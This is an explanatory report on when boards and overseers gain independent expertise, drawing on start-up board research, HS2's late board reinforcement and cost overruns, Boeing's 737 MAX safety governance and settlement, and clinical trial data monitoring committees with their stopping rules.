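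That sympathy could weaken oversight. Candidates with no investment in the company were more likely to join the board if they already had a connection with its founder, and such connections mattered more for them than for investors. Having no money in a start-up is therefore a weak sign that a director is independent of the person who runs it.

Early directors also influence who joins the board later. Venugopal and Yerramilli compared each later non-executive director with similar people who could have taken the seat, and each start-up with others the director could have joined. A past connection with an early director raised the chance of a match by 17.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 11 per cent. Connections with the founder made no significant difference at this stage. A well-chosen first director may therefore improve the board for years, but if she recruits former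 colleagues who trained where she did, they may share her blind spots.

### Survival before growth

Outside directors may also change what a young company pays attention to. *Many Startups Benefit From a Short-Term Focus* (Bruneel, Weemaes and Gaeremynck, 2022) uses surveys of 170 start-ups in Flanders, Belgium, from 2005, 2007 and 2009. In 28 per cent of them, the board included an outside director, defined as someone who did not work for the company and was not a founder or a founder's friend or relative. An investor could meet this definition, so these directors were not necessarily independent.

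Start-ups with outside directors focused more on short-term decisions, which the people involved described as putting survival ahead of growth. This link was stronger where competition was fierce or the founders had done little preparation. Companies with this short-term focus grew faster in their next phase. However, the study included fewer than 50 start-ups with outside directors. Directors also weren't assigned at random, so the results could reflect that founders who were already more careful invited outsiders onto their boards.

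A focus on survival is good for safety if the board thinks an accident could destroy the company. But the board of a company with six months of cash left may see testing as the expense that threatens its survival. A battery maker could improve its chances of reaching the next financing round by postponing a year-long fire test, even if a fire would ruin it three years later. An outside director who knows finance but not batteries might encourage the delay.

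In Aarhus BSS's *Careful who you ask to serve on the board of directors*, Lars Frederiksen of Aarhus University argues that a new venture's growth depends mainly on its directors' experience of the industry and of serving on boards, not on whether they are outsiders. This fits the research on larger companies, in which independent directors generally looked better when they knew the industry.

None of these studies randomly assigned directors, and Venugopal and Yerramilli know of no outside event that had the same effect. An accelerator, a programme that supports groups of new companies, could run a randomised experiment by offering independent directors to 200 start-ups, with 100 chosen at random to receive theirs immediately and the rest a year later. Among companies with hazardous products, researchers could compare how often each group ordered extra tests or changed a design during that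 year.

### The case for waiting

A very young company has good reasons to put off appointing independent directors. It may change its product every few weeks, while a board might meet every two or three months. Founders who have to prepare board papers and explain each change have less time to test whether the product works. Most of this effort would go into companies that don't last, since only 31 per cent of the start-ups in Venugopal and Yerramilli's study progressed to the next funding round.

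Economic theory also gives reasons for leaving founders in control at first. As Ewens and Malenko explain, a founder may work harder on an idea if nobody can take the decisions away from him once it succeeds. He also knows far more about the company than anyone else, and some of that knowledge would be lost if he had to persuade other people before acting. Both arguments weaken as the company grows and depends less on one person. But they only concern who has a majority, and a founder with two of three board seats can add one independent director without losing control.

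Founders may also choose the wrong expert. Suppose a company plans a reactor cooled by molten salt and appoints a specialist in the corrosion that salt causes. A year later, it switches to gas cooling. The specialist now knows little about the main hazard, but she still has a vote on the board, and her colleagues are used to deferring to her. Companies' needs also change in more ordinary ways. In Venugopal and Yerramilli's data, early directors were more likely to have founded companies or held patents, while later ones were more likely to have served on boards or handled mergers.

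A company can reduce this risk by starting with technical advisers who have no vote, or by appointing its first directors for short terms. Advisers can teach the founders a great deal about corrosion, and they are easy to replace if the plan changes. But they can't stop a project, and a founder who dislikes their advice can stop asking for it.

Board Agenda's *What does governance mean for early stage startups* (2026) gives practical reasons not to wait. Having to explain a bad month to a board makes founders look for the cause sooner, and early governance leaves a record of why they made their decisions. That record would be especially valuable in a hazardous business. An engineer who joins the board in year five could see whether the founders chose a valve because it performed best in tests or because it could be delivered soonest.

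The arguments for waiting to appoint independent directors are strongest while a company has only drawings and little money to lose. They become much weaker once it is about to test something that could hurt people or sign a contract that fixes the design. A sensible deadline would therefore be the first dangerous test or the first technical commitment that is hard to reverse, whichever comes first, rather than a particular financing round.

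Uncertainty about the technology also affects which expert should join the board first. A founder who hasn't chosen a reactor design can't know which kind of reactor engineer he will need. But a former nuclear regulator would know how to ask for independent tests and make sure that bad results reach the board, whichever design the founder chooses. The start-up studies looked at experience with founding and managing companies, board service, patents, mergers and stock market listings, so they provide no direct evidence about former regulators.

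## What happens when a large project strengthens its board late?

Britain is building a high-speed railway, HS2, between London and Birmingham. In 2020, the government substantially strengthened the board of HS2 Ltd, the company in charge. The company was then eleven years old and signing its largest construction contracts. Six years later, the railway's expected cost had roughly doubled, even after adjusting for inflation.

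Two official reviews examined what went wrong. James Stewart, who had run two bodies that helped the government deliver infrastructure, looked mainly at the period since 2020 in his *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025). The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), by the former National Security Adviser Sir Stephen Lovegrove, concentrated on the years after 2018 and on how officials oversaw the company. Both men relied on documents and interviews. They already knew how badly the estimates had failed, and such hindsight tends to make old warnings look clearer than they were.

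### Eleven years before the board changed

The government set up HS2 Ltd in January 2009, and the Department for Transport funds and oversees it. In 2013 the government published a business case for what it hoped would be the best and fastest railway in the world, and began asking Parliament for the power to build it. Stewart understood that the design was only 4 per cent mature then. The plan nevertheless fixed a straight route and very high speeds, which ruled out copying HS1, Britain's existing high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel.

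HS2 Ltd awarded the main civil engineering contracts, which cover work such as tunnels and viaducts, in two stages, in 2017 and 2020. Stewart found that the design was too immature both times. The company ruled out alternatives because they would have caused delay. Overruns on these contracts became by far the largest source of extra cost.

Most of the changes to the board came around and after the second award. Lovegrove found that the non-executive directors in post in 2018 needed very substantial reinforcement, which came particularly in 2020. Until the government gave the final go-ahead that year, no official from the transport department or the Treasury was a director, although one attended as an observer. A director representing the department then joined, and one for the Treasury followed in 2021.

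The company's leadership was unstable after that. The chair left in July 2021, and the permanent successor, Sir Jon Thompson, seems to have taken over only in February 2023 (Stewart also gives February 2022). When the chief executive left in September 2023, Thompson ran the company for a year while still chairing the board. Mark Wild became chief executive in December 2024, and Mike Brown, a transport executive, became chair in July 2025. The government skipped the usual competition for Brown's post, citing an urgent need to strengthen the board, according to the UK government's *Transport Secretary draws line under HS2 'mismanagement' with bold reset plan* (2025).

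The 2020 reinforcement did not give the board all the expertise it needed. Stewart, who finished his review in January 2025, found that the board still had too little experience of delivering major projects. The chair and the senior official responsible for HS2 had recommended three candidates to fill the gap, but the government appointed none of them. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander (2026) later announced six new non-executives in *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*. They were chosen on Brown's recommendation, and their skills included infrastructure delivery and health and safety.

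### What happened to the cost estimates?

The next table shows these changes alongside the estimates that Lovegrove collected for the London to Birmingham section. The estimates are in 2019 prices and include the upper limit of the allowance for unexpected costs.

| Year | Upper cost estimate | The board |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | £20.5bn | No government directors |
| 2013 | £26.8bn | No government directors |
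| 2020 | £44.6bn | New non-executives, including one for the department |
| 2023 | £54bn | Treasury director in place; chair also runs the company from September |
| 2024 | £66bn | Still short of project delivery experience |
| 2026 | £82.2bn | New chair and six new non-executives |

The cost roughly tripled in 2019 prices, but the increase looks larger in the most widely heard figures because they use different price bases. The 2013 estimate was originally £21.9 billion in 2011 prices. The 2026 range of £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion adds past spending at the prices of the time to the cost of future work, excluding future inflation. Comparing £21.9 billion with the top of that range suggests that the cost more than quadrupled.

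The figures for 2023 and 2024 also come from different organisations. The £54 billion for 2023 was the top of the department's range, when HS2 Ltd's range went up to £57 billion. The £66 billion for 2024 was the top of an interim HS2 Ltd range that neither the department nor the company's board had approved. The rise is £9 billion rather than £12 billion if HS2 Ltd's estimates are used for both years.

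The upper estimate rose by about £18 billion between 2013 and 2020 and by about £38 billion between 2020 and 2026. Alexander attributes a third of the increase since 2020 to inflation and the rest to necessary work missing from the original plan, underestimation and inefficient delivery. The plan already omitted that work and contained many of the low estimates when the new directors arrived, so the larger increase does not show that the stronger board made things worse. A better board may even make the published estimate rise faster, by insisting that managers admit to costs they had left out.

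But the reinforced board did not bring cost problems to light quickly. In 2020 the government gave HS2 Ltd a target of £40 billion and an overall limit of £45 billion. Based on overruns on past projects, the target was meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough and the limit a 75 per cent chance. HS2 Ltd told the department in autumn 2022 that it could not keep to the target, and a year later that it would probably exceed the limit too.

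### Why didn't experienced directors see the problem?

Some of HS2 Ltd's directors were experienced construction and infrastructure executives. One of them told an independent review in 2019 that the board's papers formed "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess or even identify". Lovegrove, who quotes this remark, found that little had improved by 2021, when another review described the papers as still unwieldy and inconsistent. People he interviewed also described figures that kept changing and different answers to the same question.

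The board therefore gained directors between the two reviews without gaining much better information. As in the earlier worked example, suppose that new directors raise the board's chance of understanding a problem from 30 to 80 per cent, while the chance that the information reaches them stays at 20 per cent. If the board acts on 80 per cent of the problems it understands, its chance of stopping a bad decision rises from 5 to 13 per cent. If better papers also raised the chance of the information reaching the board to 60 per cent, its chance of stopping a bad decision would rise to 38 per cent.

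HS2 Ltd's board had only weak sources of information to make up for its poor papers. The company had no internal audit team of its own and relied on a government agency, which Lovegrove thought could never have matched the size and complexity of the task. Outside engineers monitored the project, but they reported to the department, and Stewart found a backlog of their recommendations that nobody had acted on. He also found that the company's internal checks concentrated on whether staff had followed the right process for producing an estimate and did too little to test whether the estimate was right.

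The department used the same information as the board, so its oversight added less protection than it appeared to. Two groups that start from the same misleading spreadsheet will probably make the same mistake.

The size of the project made this worse. Stewart thought neither the board nor its committees had time to examine individual contracts closely. He proposed two temporary sub-boards, one for the main civil engineering contracts and one for the cost estimate, each with one or two of the company's directors and independent experts. A sub-board could spend a day examining why a tunnel's estimated cost had changed, while the full board might have ten minutes for the whole subject.

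### Independent of whom?

Several people told Lovegrove that the board, and especially its chair and executives, had become "cheerleaders" for high-speed rail. He concluded that they had developed a false sense of independence from the government. The company's job was to deliver the railway within the scope and budget the government had set, or explain clearly why it couldn't. Ministers were responsible for deciding whether Britain should have high-speed rail at all.

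Most tests of independence would not detect this problem. A director who has spent years campaigning for faster trains may have no financial tie to HS2 Ltd and no friendship with its chief executive, yet she could still find it very hard to tell ministers that the railway is not worth its cost. Advocates are useful on some boards, since a project that nobody believes in will have trouble recruiting good staff. Stewart wanted more advocacy for HS2 by 2025, because constant criticism was damaging morale. But a board made up largely of advocates would struggle to recommend delay.

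The directors who represented the department and the Treasury would count as less independent under the British governance code, because those bodies sponsored and funded the company. Yet Stewart heard very positive accounts of them. They improved the board's discussions and kept its funders informed, although he thought they had influence rather than power. HS2 Ltd seems to have needed directors who were independent of its managers and of the cause but close to the people paying for the railway.

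The government's outside advice raised a similar problem. Before the 2020 decision, it commissioned a review from Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd. He and almost all of his panel recommended going ahead, but his deputy, Lord Berkeley, published a dissenting report that questioned the costs, the schedule and the company's ability to manage the work. Lovegrove says Berkeley's estimates have proved much closer to the truth, but that there were good reasons at the time to doubt how he had reached them. Those doubts, and the fact that he was the only dissenter, probably made him easier to overrule.

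### What could the board have stopped?

Even a perfectly informed board would have had limited power over HS2. Stewart describes the board as mostly advisory, except on legal duties such as health and safety and on matters the department had delegated to it. The department had to approve any contract worth more than £50 million, which included most of HS2's contracts. A recent group of contracts for the railway's systems went through eight levels of approval, only two of them inside the company. So many approvals can weaken each one, because everyone can assume that somebody else has checked the figures.

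Ministers also wanted to keep the project moving. Supporters of HS2 feared any delay would lead to its cancellation, and managers believed delay would add to the cost. A director who asked in 2019 for another year of design work would have been arguing against all of them. Ministers would still have made the decision, but she could have given them an honest estimate, which might have changed their minds.

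This limits what we can learn from HS2 about the timing of appointments. If the government had appointed the same experts in 2012, they would have arrived before the choice of speed and route, when changes were far cheaper. But ministers were strongly attached to those choices and might have ignored the experts.

### Changing the board when the work changes

Stewart found that HS2's governance and leadership should have changed when the project moved from design to construction. During design, the most valuable director may be one who asks whether trains need to run at 360 kilometres an hour, or whether the drawings are complete enough for a contractor to price. Once construction starts, the board needs people who can tell whether contractors are working efficiently and charging correctly. Later it will need experts in systems integration (making the trains, track, signals and software work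 together), and finally people who have run a railway.

Stewart cites a 2019 government report and Oakervee's review, both of which had already made the same recommendation. He also cites a 2020 report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, which found that governance tends to change little once a large programme is under way. HS2 Ltd's board was still working from terms of reference written in 2015. Independent checks had also failed to adapt. One expert panel reviewed the main civil engineering contracts eight times before the company signed them and only once afterwards.

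A project should recruit the experts for each stage before that stage begins. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) warns that HS2 Ltd may need some skills earlier than planned, particularly in systems integration, because they matter to the management of the whole programme. A signalling engineer, for example, would be more useful on the board while the tunnels are being designed, even if no signals will be installed for years, because she can't ask for more room for her equipment once the tunnels are finished.

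Replacing the whole board at each stage would cause different problems. New directors might not know why the company had rejected a cheaper design, and HS2 Ltd already depended on a few people to remember its main decisions. If the chief executive has a say in appointments, each change would also increase co-option. Changing a few directors at a time, with some overlap, would reduce both risks. The chair could also stay while the experts around her change, if she knows enough to recognise when the board needs different people.

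Slow appointments can defeat any such plan. Stewart found that decisions on HS2 Ltd's directors had stalled in very long approval processes. He wanted the chair to lead recruitment for every seat except her own and those of the government's representatives, with the Transport Secretary giving final approval. This would be faster but would also give the chair more power to choose directors who agree with her.

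### What could a new board still change in 2025?

The strongest evidence against HS2's original plan could have justified stopping the project in 2020, but it was no longer a reason to stop by the time Brown arrived. The National Audit Office reports the department's estimates of HS2's benefit–cost ratio, the value of expected benefits for each pound of cost. If officials had known the 2026 costs when work began in 2020, the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4, which the department classes as poor value. For finishing the railway from 2026, it was between 1.5 and 6.4. The second calculation leaves out money already spent and counts the cost of cancelling, such as making abandoned sites safe.

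By then, changing the design also saved less. In 2026 the government cut the planned top speed from 360 to 320 kilometres an hour. HS2 Ltd estimates that this will save between £1 billion and £2.5 billion, roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the total cost, but slower journeys will reduce the railway's benefits by about £1.3 billion. The company will still finish the civil engineering to the original, faster specification. Figures that Stewart quotes from the National Infrastructure Commission, a government advisory body, suggest that changing the design could have saved much more in 2013. HS2 is on course to cost about £145 million per kilometre of single track, against around £90 million for HS1 and several foreign lines. Some of that gap is due to differences in terrain and tunnelling, so a plainer design would not have saved all of it.

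Late reform can still save money if it improves how the company manages the remaining work. HS2 Ltd began renegotiating its contracts in 2024 but failed, partly because it had no reliable estimate of the total cost and did not understand its suppliers' work well enough. Under a revised approach, it has since identified about £500 million of past charges the contracts do not allow. It hopes to save around £2 billion from the wider renegotiation, which the National Audit Office reported in June 2026 was running about six months late.

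Alexander reports that HS2 Ltd made over 10 per cent more progress on construction than planned in the financial year to March 2026, for the same money. It moved 25 million cubic metres of earth instead of the planned 20.8 million. These results are encouraging, but Alexander is the minister responsible, and the company may have set a cautious plan after years of missing its targets.

They are also weak evidence of the board's contribution. HS2 Ltd got a new chief executive before it got a new chair, then replaced much of its senior management. It received a four-year funding settlement and new government oversight, including a Shareholder Board on which Stewart now sits. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The reforms are also unfinished. The company and the department expect to complete them by spring 2027, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston*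 (2026), a notice for a parliamentary hearing in September, still listed gaps in HS2 Ltd's capability as a subject for questions.

### Crossrail and Berlin's airport

Crossrail, the railway under central London, opened as the Elizabeth line in 2022, more than three years late, even though it had some protections that HS2 lacked. Two public bodies sponsored it, and one of them, Transport for London, agreed to bear the first losses, which gave it a clear reason to intervene. Stewart draws two lessons from Crossrail that also apply to HS2: governance has to change as a railway moves towards systems integration and operation, and poor management information prevents good decisions.

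Crossrail is also the best argument that new leaders can rescue a project late. In the UK government's 2025 announcement, Alexander credited Wild and Brown with helping to turn Crossrail into the Elizabeth line. She had worked with them on it, so she was praising her own team. Even if she is right and good leaders can still help at that stage, the railway's completion doesn't show how much money and time they would have saved by arriving earlier.

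Politicians chaired the supervisory board of the Berlin Brandenburg airport company. Klaus Wowereit, the mayor of Berlin, was chair in May 2012, when the company called off the airport's opening because the fire protection system was not ready. The planned date was less than four weeks away. Wowereit stepped down in 2013, and the premier of the neighbouring state of Brandenburg took over. The airport opened in October 2020. Its board had more political authority than HS2 Ltd's, but the chairs were not experts in building airports. The company had also decided to manage the construction itself instead of hiring one main contractor, so a better-qualified chair might have faced many of the same difficulties.

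### Did projects with early experts do better?

The nearest example of early expert oversight in Stewart's review is Thames Tideway, a large sewer tunnel under London. Its board included financial investors and people with significant experience of major projects. The directors and executives spent three days going through the cost estimate before it became the baseline for the contracts. HS2 Ltd's directors had no comparable opportunity, and Stewart thought the company's estimates were almost impenetrable to anyone overseeing them.

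But the whole Tideway project was smaller than any one of HS2's main civil engineering contracts. It was also much simpler, began with a far more mature design and recruited about half of its delivery team from Crossrail. Its investors had their own money at risk. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show how much of Tideway's better oversight came from the directors' expertise, or how much that oversight contributed to the result. The selection problem also applies here, because well-designed projects may find it easier to attract expert directors.

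The 2012 London Olympics are another common comparison. The Olympic Delivery Authority, which built the venues, was a public body funded entirely by the public, so public funding alone can't explain HS2's failure. Stewart attributes the Games' success to tailored governance, a fully funded reserve for unexpected costs and a government united behind the project. He doesn't attribute it to the early appointment of expert directors. Unlike HS2, the Games also had a fixed opening date, which made it harder for politicians to postpone decisions or keep changing the plan.

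Stewart also compares HS2 unfavourably with Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in eastern England whose board includes representatives of outside investors. He argues that investors with money at stake demand better information and challenge rising costs. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) gives reason to doubt that these investors have enough at stake to do so. If construction costs reach £47.7 billion, the top of the government's range, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion over the plant's working life. Private investors would have to put in only an extra £30 million.

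An investor's director in that position may be independent of the managers and know a great deal about nuclear construction, but she has little financial reason to fight an overrun. The government has given up majority control of Sizewell C and will depend heavily on its influence through the boards to protect the public. The committee thinks the government should plan now for disagreements with the investors, which are most likely if costs approach the limit the investors have agreed to fund.

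## How do aviation and clinical trials set up independent safety oversight?

Boeing's directors set up an aircraft safety committee in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. In a clinical trial of a risky treatment, independent experts should ideally agree how they will oversee the trial before the first patient enrols. HS2's board gained experts too late to change the design cheaply, and Boeing's reforms came at an even later stage, when the aircraft was already carrying passengers.

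### What Boeing's directors had not asked for

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both cases, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss their claim. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. But many of the allegations came from the board's minutes and emails.

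Zurn's opinion describes a board with no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. The full board did not discuss aircraft safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers reported when they saw fit and passed on mostly favourable information. They had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX that never reached the directors.

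After the first crash, more than three weeks passed before the directors held a call about it, and attendance was optional. They accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe, and airlines kept flying it until the second crash.

Even if Boeing's board had included an expert in flight controls, she could not have acted on reports that nobody sent her, though she might have noticed that they were missing.

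### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors have a duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main legal and safety risks. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to do so bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 case. They can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or that the directors had one and knowingly ignored its reports. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors did a poor job.

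For years such claims almost always failed. That began to change in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products were linked to three deaths in 2015. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because shareholders had used company records to argue that the board had no reasonable system for monitoring food safety. Food safety was Blue Bell's most important risk because it made only food. Zurn applied the same reasoning to an aircraft maker.

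The duty requires directors to try to find out about danger, but it doesn't require them to be able to judge what they hear.

Directors also owe this duty to the company, so the law protects passengers only indirectly. In the Boeing case, shareholders sued on the company's behalf, and the directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million. FPPA's *The Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado and New York State* (2021), a statement by the two pension funds that led the case, calls this the largest sum ever recovered in Delaware for this kind of claim. Because insurers were paying, the settlement probably frightened directors less than its size suggests.

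### Expertise by court settlement

The settlement's other terms went further than the law required. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by a law firm that represented the pension funds, lists the main ones:

- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight.
- At least three directors would have "knowledge, experience and/or expertise with aviation/aerospace, engineering and/or product safety oversight".
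- The company's by-laws would separate the roles of chair and chief executive.
- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer would have to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, the committee created in 2019.
- For five years, an ombudsperson would take safety concerns from employees.

Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* adds that the new director had to join within a year and that the chair had to be independent. The court approved the agreement in February 2022.

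The wording on expertise uses "and/or" so often that a former airline finance director could count as having knowledge of aviation, and so could an engineer who had only worked on mobile phones. Neither would necessarily know how an aircraft fails or how to govern a hazardous business. Boeing could comply with directors who had only industry experience.

The reporting rule was probably more valuable, because it gave the safety committee regular information that managers could not stop at will. But that information still came from a manager. The ombudsperson also reported to the chief aerospace safety officer, so a mechanic's complaint had to pass through at least two people inside the company before it reached a director.

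### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. The aircraft landed safely, and one flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the blowout to Boeing's factory near Seattle. According to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 to repair some rivets and closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. None of the specialists who were supposed to close such plugs was on duty. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check it. Over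 later flights the plug gradually moved upwards until it came off.

The repair came four years after Boeing's directors created their safety committee and 19 months after the court approved the settlement. No director could have known about one undocumented repair, but Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), already knew that workers often failed to follow the process for recording removed parts. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* calls these failures "repetitive and systemic" and criticises the FAA for not making sure that Boeing fixed them. A safety committee that asked for the results of audits on removed parts could have seen the pattern.

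One accident is weak evidence of how often accidents happen, and the reforms may have prevented others. This failure was also very different from the first two. An expert in flight-control software might have caught the earlier design flaw but known little about training factory workers. The official reviews are better evidence because they covered how the company worked as well as what happened on one flight.

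The NTSB found that Boeing's safety management system, its formal process for finding and reducing risks, had been inadequate throughout the two years before the accident, which was almost the whole period since the settlement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that factory workers told investigators they felt pressed to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for. Many had joined after the pandemic with no background in manufacturing.

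A separate panel of experts reported to the FAA in February 2024 and reached similar conclusions about the company's culture. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report*). Employees who checked Boeing's aircraft also doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, although the ombudsperson was meant to help them do so. The panel made 53 recommendations, which it discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing. In June 2025, the NTSB was still asking the FAA to appoint another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

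Boeing says that in 2023 it set up safety boards in the parts of the company that design, build and support its aircraft. These boards can pass a risk up to the chief executive and the directors' Aerospace Safety Committee "if appropriate", so someone below the directors still decides which risks reach them.

A safety committee, a separate chair and a requirement for expert directors were not enough to give Boeing a working safety system within a few years. The new directors may still have helped, but nobody knows what would have happened without them.

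### Overseers appointed before the first patient

In 1967, outside advisers to America's National Heart Institute recommended that a formal committee review the results of large clinical trials as they accumulated. Doctors who had designed a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively, and they might treat patients differently if they knew which treatment was doing better. A data monitoring committee solves both problems by having outsiders review the early results instead.

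*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thinks these committees should work. It revises guidance from 2006, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent. But the FDA strongly recommends one for any trial in which patients are at risk of death or serious illness, although very short trials may end before a committee could usefully meet.

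The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, chooses the members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease or people experienced in running trials. At least one is a statistician, and an especially dangerous trial may also need an ethicist. The chair typically needs experience of serving on such committees and knowledge of the FDA's rules. This amounts to experience of governing a regulated hazard, and the other members can supply much of the technical knowledge. Boeing's settlement had no similar requirement for its chair.

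Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, even if they have no money at stake. A similar criterion might have excluded some of the "cheerleaders" on HS2's board.

Strict independence has a drawback in clinical trials too. The researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that develop drugs for it, so the FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude the best candidates. It suggests that the sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors explain the trial to the committee in an open session, then leave while the committee discusses the comparative results in private. Company boards could easily do the same by questioning the engineers first and then deciding without them.

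Trial sponsors still choose and pay their overseers, who therefore have the same reason as company directors to avoid a reputation for causing trouble. The main protection is the charter, which limits what sponsors or overseers can change once results start to arrive.

The charter sets out the committee's purpose, the questions it will answer and the recommendations it can make. It also specifies when members will meet, which analyses they will receive, how many must attend and who may see the data. Every member should agree to the charter before the first look at the results, and ideally before any patient joins. If the trial's design allows planned changes, such as dropping a dose, the FDA wants the committee to discuss possible scenarios with the sponsor during the design stage.

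### Who sees the results?

In most trials, only the data monitoring committee and an independent statistician can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running. The sponsor, the treating doctors and the ethics boards that approved the trial generally cannot. The overseers therefore know more than the managers about the most important question, whereas a company's board almost always knows less than its managers.

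An invented example shows why this access is valuable. Suppose 2,000 elderly patients take part in a trial at 50 hospitals, half of them on a new drug and half on a placebo. Over a year, 38 patients on the drug and 20 on the placebo have heart attacks. Each hospital sees about one heart attack, which is unremarkable at that age, so no doctor has reason to blame the drug. The committee can compare the totals for the two groups, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2 per cent of the time.

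The statistician prepares the report directly from the trial's data. A sponsor that wanted to hide heart attacks would have to tamper with the records, which is far harder than leaving a slide out of a board presentation.

The committee also sees data on whether the drug works. A rise in heart attacks might be acceptable if the drug prevented many more cancer deaths, but not if it only relieved a rash.

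But the committee can only make recommendations. The sponsor decides whether to stop the trial, so it has the final authority, as a company's board would. Ignoring a warning is still risky, because the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the underlying safety problem to the FDA. The FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety-related recommendation.

### A stopping rule with three looks

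Looking at results early creates a danger of its own. Suppose that a trial of a heart drug has 3,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, and the committee compares deaths after each 1,000 patients have finished. Statisticians measure the difference with

z = (death rate on placebo − death rate on drug) ÷ standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of a difference caused by chance. If the drug does nothing, a single comparison will give a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 per cent of the time. If the committee looks three times and stops whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction, the chance of a false result rises to about 11 per cent.

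In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as patients accumulate. For three equally spaced looks, it is

boundary at look k = 2.004 × √(3 ÷ k)

This keeps the total chance of a false result at 5 per cent. The next table applies it to invented results for a drug that has no effect but, by chance, looks effective early on.

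| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 32 | 2.07 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 84 | 1.24 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 150 | 141 | 0.56 | 2.00 |

A committee that used a boundary of 1.96 at every look would stop at the first one and report that the drug cut deaths by 36 per cent. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it would stop then only if the drug group had 21 deaths or fewer, so the trial continues. By the end, the difference has shrunk to 6 per cent and could easily be due to chance. The rule makes it only a little harder to show that a working drug works, because the final boundary is only slightly higher than 1.96.

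Choosing the stopping boundary in advance also removes the temptation to fit it to the results. A sponsor that had already seen a z of 2.07 could easily find reasons to set the boundary at 2. A rocket company makes much the same mistake if it repeats a failed test until the engine passes and then reports only the pass.

Committees usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If the 50 early deaths had been on the drug and the 32 on the placebo, the committee could reasonably stop without waiting for a z of −3.47, because more patients would die during the wait. Members also use judgement, and the FDA wants them to consider a drug's side effects and whether its benefit will last, even when the drug passes the boundary for benefit.

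### How well do the committees work?

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic success for trial monitoring boards. In the 1980s, doctors widely gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. When the trial's monitoring board reviewed the results in 1989, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, so the board recommended stopping those drugs. Comparing deaths exposed a mistake that specialists had shared for years and that another expert might not have caught.

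The painkiller Vioxx shows how much a monitoring committee depends on the design of the trial it oversees. In a trial called VIGOR, which ended in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The committee saw an excess of heart problems during the trial and let it continue. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the results could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck, which made Vioxx, favoured the second explanation. In September 2004, the committee for a later trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo recommended stopping that trial because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug within days. Millions of people had taken it in the meantime. An adviser on VIGOR's design could have asked what the committee would do if the groups differed in heart attacks, and found that it would have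 no good way to decide.

Committees can also help correct a sponsor in public, but they have no power to do it alone. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board told AstraZeneca and US health officials that the company had used outdated results, and the officials published the concern the next day. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 per cent.

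Stopping a trial early because the treatment seems to work can give misleading results, even when a committee oversees the trial. Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for this reason with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. Treatments looked considerably better in the trials that stopped early, especially the smaller ones, whether or not there was a formal stopping rule. Such a rule limits how often a useless drug looks effective, but a trial that stops when its results are at a high point still tends to exaggerate how well a good drug works.

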